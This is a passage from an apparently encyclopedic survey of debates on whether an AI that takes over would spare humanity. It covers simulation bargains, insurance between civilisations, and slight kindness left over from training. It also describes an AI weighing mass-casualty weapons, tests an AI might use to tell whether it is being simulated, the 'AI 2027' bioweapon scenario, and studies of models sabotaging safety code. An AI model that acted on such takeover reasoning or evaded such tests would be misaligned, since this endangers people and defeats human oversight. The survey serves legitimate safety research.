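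A real AI that had just taken over would see the same things as a simulated one, so it would have to choose without knowing which it was. It would have to rewrite itself before finding out, because an AI that waited would spare people only if they were simulated. After the rewrite, a real AI can conquer the rest of the universe and become confident that it is real, but it will no longer be willing to harm the people on Earth. Making a goal permanent may be difficult even for an AI, and Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed.

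He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would give it two planets if it left only some people permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran them as uploads with experiences like those of the originals. He would add ten planets for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants did not really object to.

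### One planet against ten

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values ten planets ten times as much as one. Let *p* be the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it is real. Sparing people is worthwhile if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi gives an example in which half of all civilisations keep control of their AIs, and each of those civilisations runs two simulations of a takeover. For every 100 civilisations, there are 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so *p* is two thirds. The AI can expect to gain about 6.3 planets by sparing the Earth.

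More generally, if sparing people costs *c* and the reward is *r*, the AI should spare them if *p* is more than *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*). The chance *p* itself depends on how many civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. Let *s* be the share that keep control of their AIs, and suppose that each of them runs *n* simulated takeovers. There are then *sn* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *s* real ones, and the condition becomes

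*nr* > *c*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

The left side is the total each successful civilisation pays. If only 1% of civilisations succeed, there are 99 failed worlds for every successful civilisation, so each successful one has to pay more than 99 planets to save one planet in each failed world. A paperclip-maximising AI is indifferent to whether a civilisation pays 100 planets in one simulation or one planet in each of 100 simulations.

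Soares and several other commenters on Matolcsi's post made the same point, and concluded that the simulations were a distraction. In their view, the survivors are offering the AI part of their universe in return for part of its own, and only need to predict whether it will accept. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an ideally rational AI. He would still rather give the AI ten planets in each of a million simulations than ten million planets in one, because a young AI might not be ideally rational. It might ignore an abstract bargain with another universe but take seriously a high chance that someone was watching it. Even an AI that followed causal decision theory could be persuaded this way, because if it is in a simulation, its behaviour causes the reward.

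Matolcsi first hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. Such an AI might hand the world over to a successor that shared human goals if the simulators guaranteed the original AI's survival. Greenblatt replied that if such promises could win over an AI, other civilisations would make them too, and would bid for everything the AI owned. Matolcsi conceded that this part of his plan was less likely to work.

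### When the price is a delay

Ten planets would be far too little to compensate the AI if sparing people slowed it down. By Ord's figures, a year's delay would lose it one part in 5 billion of everything within reach. Matolcsi estimates that the loss could be larger if aliens are expanding towards the AI, but no more than one part in 100 million. He assumes that the nearest aliens are at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would probably have reached Earth already.

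With these losses as *c*, the formula gives the smallest share of its resources that each successful civilisation would have to pay.

| Share of civilisations that keep control of their AIs | Payment for a year's delay, with no aliens nearby | Payment for a year's delay, with aliens approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 11 million |
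| 1% | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in a million |
| One in a million | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 100 |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about the survival of their friends and families to raise about one part in ten million. That would cover a year's delay in the first two rows, and in the third row if no aliens were nearby. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, the shares of 80 people would make up one part in 100 million. He also doubts the delay would last a year. A careful AI would want to be sure it could control its probes before launching them, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

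But an AI would give up much more by holding back during the takeover itself. If using weapons of mass destruction raised its chance of winning by one in a million, refraining would lose it ten times as much as it would gain from Matolcsi's one part in ten million. He accepts this, and expects that such an AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason but might well bomb the United States. His proposal gives an AI a reason to spare the people still alive after it has won.

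### Would the simulators reward kindness?

Soares had argued against earlier versions of the idea in 2022. He saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to people. They might just as easily reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews.

Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as misaligned AIs to simulate the moment before a takeover. Some of those descendants might remember living through that moment and fearing for their children. He wrote his post partly to give a future AI evidence that people like him would want to make the payments.

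The objection also depends on whether other simulators' wishes conflict with sparing people. An AI could make corkscrews across a thousand galaxies and still leave the Earth alone. The objection succeeds only if the AI expects comparable rewards for harming people, or for something it cannot do while sparing them.

One commenter suggested that victorious AIs might offer such rewards too. An AI that had conquered its universe could run simulations in which young AIs prospered by ignoring humans, and it would have far more resources for this than the few humans who survived elsewhere. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that most of what is needed goes to the rewards. An AI that values all planets equally would not give up several planets so that another AI could have one more, whereas many people would gladly give up several planets to save an Earth.

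Another commenter asked why people should not already be kinder to crows, in case the descendants of intelligent crows rule some other universe and reward species that treated crows well. Matolcsi thought this much less likely, because no crow 50 million years ago feared that primates would drive it extinct and resolved to reward them for mercy. Still, the example shows that an AI could imagine many different civilisations that might reward it.

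### Could the AI tell that it was real?

Soares also expects that an AI would recognise the real world when it reached it, because reality contains far more computing power than people could put into a simulation. The AI could test for that power by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. It could also make brilliant stock trades and see whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were involved.

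This is a strong argument against simulations that people might run today, but Matolcsi's simulators would control many galaxies. A young AI confined to one planet could not run a computation too large for them to simulate, and the simulators could interfere with its senses or even its thoughts. The AI also could not know what physics allowed outside the simulation.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares tried a subtler argument. Survivors in one branch of reality cannot see which AIs have arisen in other branches, so they have to invent plausible ones. There are vastly more plausible AIs than real ones, so hardly any simulation would match a real AI. Soares compared the problem to a gas that has spread through a box from one corner. Anyone can make up a plausible arrangement of the particles, but if time ran backwards from it, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner.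 He concluded that an AI with a seemingly orderly history could be almost certain it was real.

Matolcsi replied that the AI would know no more than the simulators about which histories were real. It might observe its planet's gravity or its maker's name, but each detail would be about as surprising in reality as in a simulation. An AI that initially put its chance of being simulated at two-thirds should therefore keep that estimate after looking around.

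The two men agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and began writing out their positions in private. Before any judges saw them, Soares conceded that his argument about invented AIs was wrong. The simulators could wait for a species to evolve naturally in their own territory and use its AI as their sample instead of inventing one. At least one other commenter still thought Soares's original argument was right.

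Soares did not think the concession changed much. If the simulators are already in the same region of space as the AI, they don't need to hide. They could buy the AI's makers from it, which would be an ordinary sale to aliens. But an AI that expects a sale may need only records, whereas one following Matolcsi's rules must commit to sparing living people before it knows whether anyone will pay.

### Survivors too poor to pay

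If almost no civilisations keep control of their AIs, the few that do may be unable to pay for all the rest. Soares warns that a 20% chance of success for humanity does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. The outcome might be nearly the same in every branch, and people might not know which outcome it is, just as someone can be unsure of a digit of pi even though it is fixed.

He illustrates this with coin tosses. If humanity could have succeeded only by winning 75 tosses in a row, it succeeds in about one branch in 4 × 10²². The survivors could hardly buy a single star for those who lost, even with everything they owned. The exact limit depends on a star's share of the resources within reach. If a star system is 10⁻²⁴ of those resources, as Soares has estimated elsewhere, the limit is nearly 80 tosses. By Ord's estimate of the Sun's share of all starlight within reach, it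 is about 66.

The limit is much lower for keeping people alive on Earth, because a year's delay would lose the AI far more than giving up a star would. Survivors could not compensate it if success required more than about 32 lucky tosses. Even if one civilisation in a billion succeeded, each successful one would have to give up a fifth of its resources. Preserving people as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, and the limit for compensating it would then be about 40 tosses.

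Matolcsi thinks that success is much less rare than this. He also argues against counting only the civilisations that branch off from the present. The payers only need to resemble us closely enough to have had the same fears and the same idea, so their history could have separated from ours 200 years ago. If success still seemed rare, the payers could simulate civilisations even less competent than ours, or worlds inside a smaller universe. A real AI would then have to suspect that its makers were unusually incompetent, or that the universe outside had far more resources than its own.

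Greenblatt challenged the 75 tosses by arguing that a single chance event decades ago could have prevented Soares from being born. If Soares's work reduces the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, small accidents must change the outcome far more often than 75 tosses would imply. Greenblatt admitted that a success rate of one in 10 billion would still leave the survivors in a poor position to trade. But the argument sets only a lower limit on that rate, and many other accidents could have changed the outcome.

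Soares then said his figure was for an extreme case, where people could already hear self-replicating factories approaching. He agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could begin 50 years earlier, since they could change who was born. But he thought the survivors would then be less closely related to the people who died, and would have many more lost populations to consider. The formula above already includes the number of lost populations. If 1% of civilisations succeed, the payments remain small even though each survivor has to pay for 99 others. The weaker relationship matters more, because it affects whether survivors would want to pay at all.

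### Other uses for the money

Soares guesses that survivors would prefer to spend their resources at home. He thinks one large universe could contain more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people usually have more fun together than alone in separate rooms. If so, giving up several planets to save one would look wasteful to anyone who wanted as much happiness as possible.

Matolcsi agrees that a strict utilitarian should refuse the deal, but he thinks ordinary morality gives people a special reason not to let their friends and children die, and that a small minority who feel strongly about this could make all the payments. He finds it odd that people would warn that AI will kill everyone's children but be unwilling to set aside a billionth of a future universe to prevent it.

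Several commenters proposed a simpler way to help, in which the survivors would simulate people who were about to be killed, take them out of the simulation and give them a home in the survivors' own universe. This would avoid any bargain with an AI, but the original people would still die. Whether it is a good substitute depends on whether one cares about preventing those deaths or about having such people exist somewhere.

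People who intend to pay may also change their minds once they are safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his future earnings on comic books, a vow he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his fortune on action figures. The commenter doubted that people who had found a good use for every star would still see a small fraction as trivial.

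Others advised him not to bind himself, because agents who make firm promises across universes might expose themselves to blackmail. So he promised only to remember how frightening the present was and to support some scheme of this kind unless someone found a serious problem with it. The AI would therefore have to guess what the survivors would decide, but it does not need to be certain. If there is only an even chance that they would pay, doubling the payment makes up for the risk.

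### Offers and threats

An earlier version of the idea was to punish simulated AIs that harmed people. Soares argues that a sensible AI would ignore such threats, because an agent known to give in to threats will attract more of them. The people making the threat would also have to carry it out after seeing it fail, using their own resources for no benefit.

Matolcsi rejects punishment as well, mainly on moral grounds. He wants simulation to leave every AI better off, including those that refuse to cooperate, and would usually let them run on a computer afterwards. Offering ten planets to a paperclip maximiser's simulated counterparts does not make the maximiser worse off.

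The distinction is less clear for some AIs, such as one that cares only about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies. If this AI refuses to cooperate, the simulators lower its average by running many copies of it on small computers. Without the scheme, it would have had a whole universe to itself. Soares therefore regards the offer as a threat to such an AI and expects the AI to ignore it. His objection does not apply to an AI that cares about what happens in the world, such as how many paperclips exist.

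Even a good offer works only if the AI takes it seriously. Matolcsi points out that some people are shrewd in politics but would laugh at any argument about simulations, and an AI might be the same. One commenter thought that an AI that accepted every such argument would never take over the world, because anyone could trick it out of its resources.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could in effect insure one another. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Each planet's inhabitants would gladly give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If they agree that any planet that succeeds will pay the AIs on the others to spare people, everyone survives unless all three fail. The chance that a given planet's inhabitants are killed falls from 50% to 12.5%.

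Soares replied that a competent civilisation could think a little longer, realise that it was in no danger and decline to join. He compared joining to sharing an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join the pool at the age of ten, before any of them had started smoking. Similarly, a civilisation has a reason to accept the deal before it finds out whether it is competent. Agents that follow functional decision theory might honour such a deal even if nobody had actually made it, because they choose the policy that would have been best from that earlier point of view.

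This reminded Soares of a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. He suspected that competent civilisations would find better insurance, for example by making deals with AIs that their own rebels might have built. But he also worked out what the pool might pay. Suppose that each member promises a millionth of its resources, that one member in a thousand succeeds, and that all but a thousandth of the payment goes on finding the right AIs and outbidding rival offers. Each losing civilisation then receives

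10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of a universe. A trillionth would compensate an AI for a delay of about two days, which might be enough time to preserve people's brains but probably not to keep the Earth livable. Without the final factor of a thousand, the payment would cover a delay of five years, so the outcome depends heavily on how efficient the pool is.

The benefit of insurance also depends on whether civilisations fail independently. If the three planets in Greenblatt's example always succeeded or failed together, insurance would leave their chance of being killed at 50%. Soares thinks failures may be very closely linked, because controlling AI may be equally difficult everywhere. Greenblatt accepted that they were linked, but still expected more than one civilisation in a thousand to survive even if the problem proved unusually hard.

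### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Insurance requires civilisations to find out who died and which AI to pay. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a looser kind of cooperation, now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It extends the prisoner's dilemma with two stars to a universe with an enormous number of agents.

In a large enough universe, many agents reason about cooperation in much the same way but want different things. If one of them gives some weight to what the others want, rather than helping them only when it suits its own goals, that is evidence that the others will do the same. Each agent can therefore expect to do better by acting on a compromise between all their goals, which means using a little of its own territory for what the others want.

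A misaligned AI that accepted this argument would try to infer what the other agents want. Some of them may be evolved species, or AIs that serve such species, and may want species like humanity to survive. The AI would be unusually well placed to help, because nobody else can save the people of Earth. Even if it didn't care about them for their own sake, it would behave much like an AI that cared about them slightly.

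Even a tiny weight on human survival could be enough. Suppose that agents who want lost species to survive have a millionth of the total weight in the compromise, and that they value the survival of Earth's people as much as a ten-thousandth of a reachable universe. The AI should then be willing to give up one part in 10 billion of its resources, about six times what it would lose from a month's delay. If those agents valued the survival of Earth's people a hundred times less, the AI should refuse to wait a month, but it might still preserve human brains.

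No one knows what these weights would be. Agents that want as much happiness as possible might prefer the AI to build new happy minds, and others might want something that could not exist alongside people. The AI would also have to believe that its own decision was strong evidence about the decisions of very different minds. An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to cooperate, since it could not affect them.

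Timing is also a problem for any trade that relies on prediction. An AI has to decide whether to spare people during a takeover and soon afterwards, when it is still bad at predicting distant civilisations. Greenblatt pointed out that if its early decisions do not depend on what those civilisations would do, they have no reason to reward those decisions. Matolcsi's simulations partly avoid this problem, because even an AI that predicts poorly can understand that someone may be watching.

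### The people inside the simulations

To protect people in worlds where AI takes over, Matolcsi's simulators would have to create many more worlds that appear to contain people. A million simulations of today's Earth would have about 8 quadrillion inhabitants. If the AI is a paperclip maximiser, the simulators could run far fewer simulations and reward it more in each, but they would lose the advantage Matolcsi sees in making the AI think it is probably simulated.

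Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. Ideally, the simulated people would be actors from outside the simulation who had agreed to take part, or philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If the AI could detect the difference, the simulators would have to use people who really felt things, and would then owe them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He admits that not everyone believes later happiness can compensate for every harm.

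The simulators could not use an actor in place of the AI itself. If they refused to create AIs with experiences, a real AI that had experiences would know it was not in a simulation and could safely kill everyone. The rule about gladness leaves a similar gap, because an AI that found its existence constantly miserable might conclude that no decent simulator would have made it, so it must be real. Matolcsi would rather accept this risk than create such an AI.

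Greenblatt noted that survivors could avoid these problems if they could predict an AI's choice without simulating it. Matolcsi was unsure whether anyone could predict such a complicated mind accurately without creating something that had experiences. He also accepted that people alive today may already be in the kind of simulation he describes. In that case, the simulators would be testing the AI and might expect nothing in particular from the people.

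## Small preferences for humans left over from training

Aliens and distant survivors can give an AI a reason to keep people only if they want people to survive. The AI might also want this itself, if only slightly, because training that otherwise failed could still leave it with a weak terminal preference about humans. A patient AI in full control would give up very little by keeping people, so much of the argument about human survival depends on how likely such a preference is and what an AI with one would do.

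### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano made his case in 2023 in comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where Soares argues that an AI would not automatically share the broad sympathy many people feel for other kinds of beings. Christiano accepted this but objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He uses *kindness* to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want.

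He begins with humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He is confident that people would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of creatures too weak to demand anything. An AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to preserve people in some form, so anyone who is sure that it won't care enough to do this must be sure that it will be about a million times less kind than people are.

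Training would hardly push against such a small amount of kindness, since an AI that spent a trillionth of its effort on it would do practically as well at every task. Whether it has any would then depend on accidents of how minds form, and Christiano thinks that a messy mind gives these accidents many chances to happen. Suppose that an AI ends up with 1,000 separate motives, each with one chance in a thousand of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

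1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even if that motive had only a billionth of the total weight, it would be a thousand times stronger than one with a trillionth. But the calculation assumes the motives are independent. If they all came from the same reward and shared its flaws, the chance could be close to one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to roughly ten accidents. For example, human ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of them, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to understand one another. He thought that other evolved species would probably not repeat these accidents and that an AI almost certainly would not. But Christiano argued from the same list that if ten different accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds probably have some of their own. AIs have obvious candidates, because developers train them to imitate people,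 many of whom are kind, and reward them for treating users well.

Another objection is that people single out kindness as a trait an AI might share only because humans happen to have it. Humans also like art, but it would be silly to infer that an AI will. Christiano agrees about art, since people ask about it only because they happen to like it. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it will be kind to them, whatever the species itself is like. This answers the charge of bias well, though humans are still the only species to generalise from.

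Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human desires before humans were very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it. For this reason, one commenter whom Christiano had persuaded about aliens remained doubtful about AIs. Christiano had already argued that this objection works only if kindness is a handicap. Kindness is usually an advantage for an AI that talks to customers, but it might well be a handicap for one trained mainly to win contests or make money.

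### Wanting humans, helping them and leaving them alone

An AI with a slight preference about humans might want some to exist, much as a collector wants a complete set. It might want people to have good lives. Or it might leave humans alone only because it dislikes trampling on any being that already exists. Each of these preferences would lead it to treat people quite differently.

| What the AI wants | Would it create humans if there were none? | Would it replace the people now alive? | What might satisfy it? |
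|---|---|---|---|
| Humans to exist | Yes | Yes, if it liked the new ones better and still counted them as human | A small population, perhaps regrown from stored DNA |
| Humans to do well | Not necessarily | Perhaps, if the new ones scored higher on its idea of a good life | People who are happy by its standards |
| To respect beings already present | No | No | Leaving people some space and not interfering |

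A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI whose values come loosely from human culture would likely develop the preference in the last row by default. The commenter described this preference as respect for the boundaries of *moral patients*, or beings whose interests count morally. An AI with this motive would spare octopus people as readily as it would spare humans, though it might give them only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe, with no prospect of growth.

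The commenter once found this implausible, because a superintelligence with a precise goal takes whatever serves that goal. But somebody has to choose the goal. If the first powerful AIs have scruples as messy as people's and build successors that faithfully serve them, they will not choose a goal that offends those scruples, even if that seems to waste resources. The argument depends on what the first AIs are like, and the commenter accepts that humanity has no protection if they don't mind wiping it out. The first AIs would also have to give their successors the goals they intended, which humans in this scenario failed to do with them.

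*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on a similar motive. People probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no effort. Learning from human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave AIs with about that much regard for humanity. One reader answered that humans have treated indigenous peoples badly and driven other species to extinction. Another pointed out that people spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity in existence. The first reader agreed, but added that humans would not get to choose what counted as "existence".

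Some people do feel the restraint the argument depends on. On Lex Fridman's podcast, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by extremely slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. Fridman would want their society to change, but the two eventually agreed that he would not slaughter the aliens to escape.

A reader of Soares's post on cosmopolitan values offered their own attitude toward chickens as a counterexample to human kindness. The reader wishes chickens well and would give up a great deal to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. This attitude can still meet Christiano's definition of kindness, which requires protecting the animals now alive but not caring whether the species continues. An AI with the same attitude might let everyone live out a comfortable life without caring whether humanity continued after them.

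### Why Soares expects AIs to lack it

Soares had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that training would probably not make an AI kind, even if its makers were trying to. People evolved to be nice because it helped their ancestors form alliances and raise more children. But an ally can earn trust without caring about anyone, for instance through a long record of honesty. An AI might also let others read its mind, or merge with its allies. If these worked as well as kindness, training would not have to produce kindness.

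Even minds that come to share their allies' aims could vary widely in how they do so. Soares asks how much of its allies' aims such a mind would adopt, how long it would stay patient, and which kinds of cheating would provoke it. Power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

Soares also suspects that empathy depends on how human brains work. People may use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain comes close to feeling it. An AI might have nothing like pain, or might represent humans in a different format from the one it uses for itself. It could then predict suffering well without feeling anything about it. He offers this only as an example of how a different kind of mind might respond differently to the same training.

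These arguments give good reason to heed Soares's warning against relying on niceness to make an AI safe. They are weaker against Christiano's argument, which requires only a little kindness. An AI that builds trust mainly through honesty could still have picked up a weak concern for people from the human writing it learned from. Soares's doubts about whether this would be the right kind of concern are harder to answer.

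### Beings the AI would like better

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on it. They then list ways in which this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
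- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and all but the most cautious ruin their own lives or minds with foolish wishes.
- It holds humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s, when its training began.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.
- It puts everyone into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first person to master the controls becomes dictator until the stars burn out.

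The two authors say that none of these is a prediction. They argue that the same few words can describe many different preferences, few of which would give people a future they would welcome. An AI's other preferences would also interfere. They imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever.

Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks people who met a young alien species would be more inclined to teach it the meaning of friendship than to fulfil its wishes. Christiano replied that ordinary people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated the help. Respecting a person's wishes usually includes letting them run their own life, which doesn't require a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Another commenter asked why a cautious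 helper wouldn't leave the aliens alone.

Soares answered that people can ruin themselves through steps they agree to at the time. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. He worried that an AI might give humanity power before humanity was wise enough to use it. This is a real danger, but most people would not equate it with being killed, and Christiano was arguing only about whether a slightly kind AI would do something its beneficiaries considered as bad as death.

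The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI with more or less random drives might keep the people it found and warp them. He put the chance of this at one in a thousand or higher. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, explained how this might happen. An AI that cared about something human-like would probably care most about an exaggerated ideal of it, as some birds prefer sitting on an oversized artificial egg to sitting on their own. For an AI that began as a language model, the ideal human might be a mind far better than any real person at producing internet text. Habryka stressed that this example was very speculative. He doubted he would count many such beings as human, although the AI might.

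Such facsimiles are a likely result if the AI wants humans to exist, or to do well by the AI's standards, because it could satisfy either preference better by changing people than by leaving them as they are. An AI that respected people's boundaries would not make most of these changes. The danger of facsimiles therefore depends less on how strongly the AI cares than on whether it cares about a type of being or about the particular people it finds.

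*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, has a "race" ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains, and the AI stores the copies to study or revive later. It also engineers human-like creatures that differ from people as corgis differ from wolves. These creatures sit all day in office-like rooms, looking at reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it, which satisfies some of the AI's drives.

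The scenario is fiction by people who forecast AI, not evidence that it will happen. But it shows how an AI could keep a preference from its training and satisfy it without the people who trained it. Developers reward an AI when they approve of its work, so the AI might come to want approval from something like a human. A creature bred to approve would give it more approval than any real person could.

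### When a weak preference gets nothing

Christiano's argument also assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people will give them a small share of its resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called this a fallacy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

An AI could prefer that humans survive and still let them die because the preference is too weak. Suppose it can either expand at once, letting everyone die, and get 20 billion galaxies, or wait a month to protect people and, by Ord's figures, get a quarter of a galaxy less. If it values human survival as much as a hundredth of a galaxy, it prefers a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them. But to protect them it would have to give up 25 times as much as it values their survival, so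 it lets them die.

The result changes if the AI values people, or galaxies, in a different way.

| How the AI values things | Loss from waiting a month | Value of human survival | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each galaxy is worth 1, and humanity is worth a hundredth of a galaxy | 0.25 | 0.01 | No |
| Each galaxy is worth 1, and humanity is worth a billionth of them all | 0.25 | 20 | Yes |
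| Total value is the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies, and humanity is worth 0.01 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | Yes |

In the last row, every doubling of the AI's territory is worth the same to it, so losing part of one galaxy among billions matters very little to it. Even the AI in the first row would accept a delay of about a day. If it valued a stored brain as highly as a living person, it would accept the same delay to preserve people's brains, and a day might be long enough to do that.

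Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring in the second row, where the AI would still set aside a billionth of its resources after learning how vast they were. He finds this natural, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this described people well, but not a typical AI trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a system for how well it does.

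The commenter is right that a weak preference does not guarantee even a small share, but some motives don't involve weighing gains against losses. Most people who refuse to rob a neighbour have never calculated how much the neighbour's property would be worth to them. If an AI respected boundaries in this way, a larger universe would tempt it less than it would tempt the AI in the first row.

A weak preference could also fail because the AI has to act on it many times. The same commenter imagined an AI that usually picks the option it likes more but sometimes picks the other. If such an AI has a one in ten chance of choosing to preserve the Earth in a single decision, and preserving the Earth takes six such decisions in a row, each made independently, the chance falls to one in a million. An AI that decided once and kept to its plan would avoid this problem. Still, an AI's answer to a quick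 question about what it would choose may be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project.

Small preferences can also compete with one another. An AI might slightly want to make the Earth beautiful, restore its ecosystems or turn it into a model of law-abiding order, and people might not survive any of these projects unless the AI moved them to a shelter, as Greenblatt suggests. Preferences about the people themselves are harder to reconcile. One commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would not also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, and thought that dying might be better than finding out whether it did. Christiano, who was arguing only against complete indifference, agreed that this was possible.

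### What tests of existing models show

Researchers can at least ask today's AIs what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. They looked for a single scale of value that would explain all the choices. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better, and the largest models very rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and yet C to A.

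The team also varied quantities, such as the number of lives at stake in different countries, to measure how much of one thing a model treated as equal to another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. So the model valued human lives, but in proportions that its makers surely didn't intend. Christiano could cite this as a sign of messy preferences that include some concern for people, and Soares as a sign that the concern comes out distorted.

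The values rose roughly with the logarithm of the quantity, as in the last row of the table above, where a weak preference for humans is enough. But the models were answering hypothetical questions and gave up nothing. They also had to pick one outcome even if they were nearly indifferent.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model's attitude to people can change very easily. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions on unrelated subjects about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security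 class. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the team reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

Later experiments suggest that how easily the change can be reversed depends on the setting. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) restored a model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then sabotaged code meant for safety research in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

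These results count against the idea that a friendly manner reveals a stable concern for people. They are little help in settling whether an AI would have the trace of concern Christiano has in mind, because no practical number of questions could distinguish an AI that would devote a trillionth of its resources to people from one that would devote nothing. The models were also choosing between answers in a conversation, whereas an AI that had taken over could remake people and their surroundings. It might then find an easier way to satisfy a preference that had led to kind answers in a chat.

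### Preferences that survive reflection

A superintelligence would probably notice conflicts among its own preferences and try to resolve them. Soares thinks any kindness it had would then probably disappear. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he imagines an AI that is kind when it reasons about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it might decide the game theory was right and remove its kindness. Or it might find that it is nice only when it can see a smiling human through its camera. It could resolve this by becoming nice to everyone or by no longer being nice to anyone.

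Soares also gives the example of someone who enjoys sneering at political opponents but feels a faint doubt about it, and stops after thinking it over, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. He uses this to show that reflection can turn small differences into large ones. But the example also supports Christiano, because the weak motive that prevails is the decent one. Reflection might similarly magnify an AI's slight concern for people.

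One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argued that an AI with any kindness at all would steer its development towards something it could still recognise as kind, because agents don't knowingly become something that horrifies them. Habryka replied that the process need not horrify the AI. He said he knows people who have calmly reasoned their way to moral views that horrify him, and that an AI would differ from him much more than they do.

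Habryka also expects reflection to weaken special concern for beings that already exist. He suspects he might end up giving the people alive in 2022 no more weight than the minds that could exist instead. He would see this as a better understanding of what his kindness had been aimed at, not as giving up kindness. An AI that reached the same conclusion might replace humanity with beings it thought deserved the resources more.

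Christiano thinks this kind of impartiality is common among utilitarians and rare among everyone else. He doesn't believe people would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing beings if they had a long time to think. Both are predicting how minds would change after far more reflection than anyone has ever done, and neither has an example of a human or an AI that has completed it.

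## Estimates of whether humans would be kept

Several people have given numerical estimates of what would happen to humanity after an AI takeover. These are personal judgements, since nobody has observed such a takeover and there are no data to calibrate them. Christiano once told readers to treat a list of his guesses about AI risk as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The estimates are still useful for finding where people disagree, as long as each person explains the steps behind them. Greenblatt explains his in the most detail.

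### How Greenblatt reaches his figures

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt supposes that an AI has taken over and considers three things that could kill people: the AI's industrial expansion, a wish to kill or drastically alter them, and the takeover itself.

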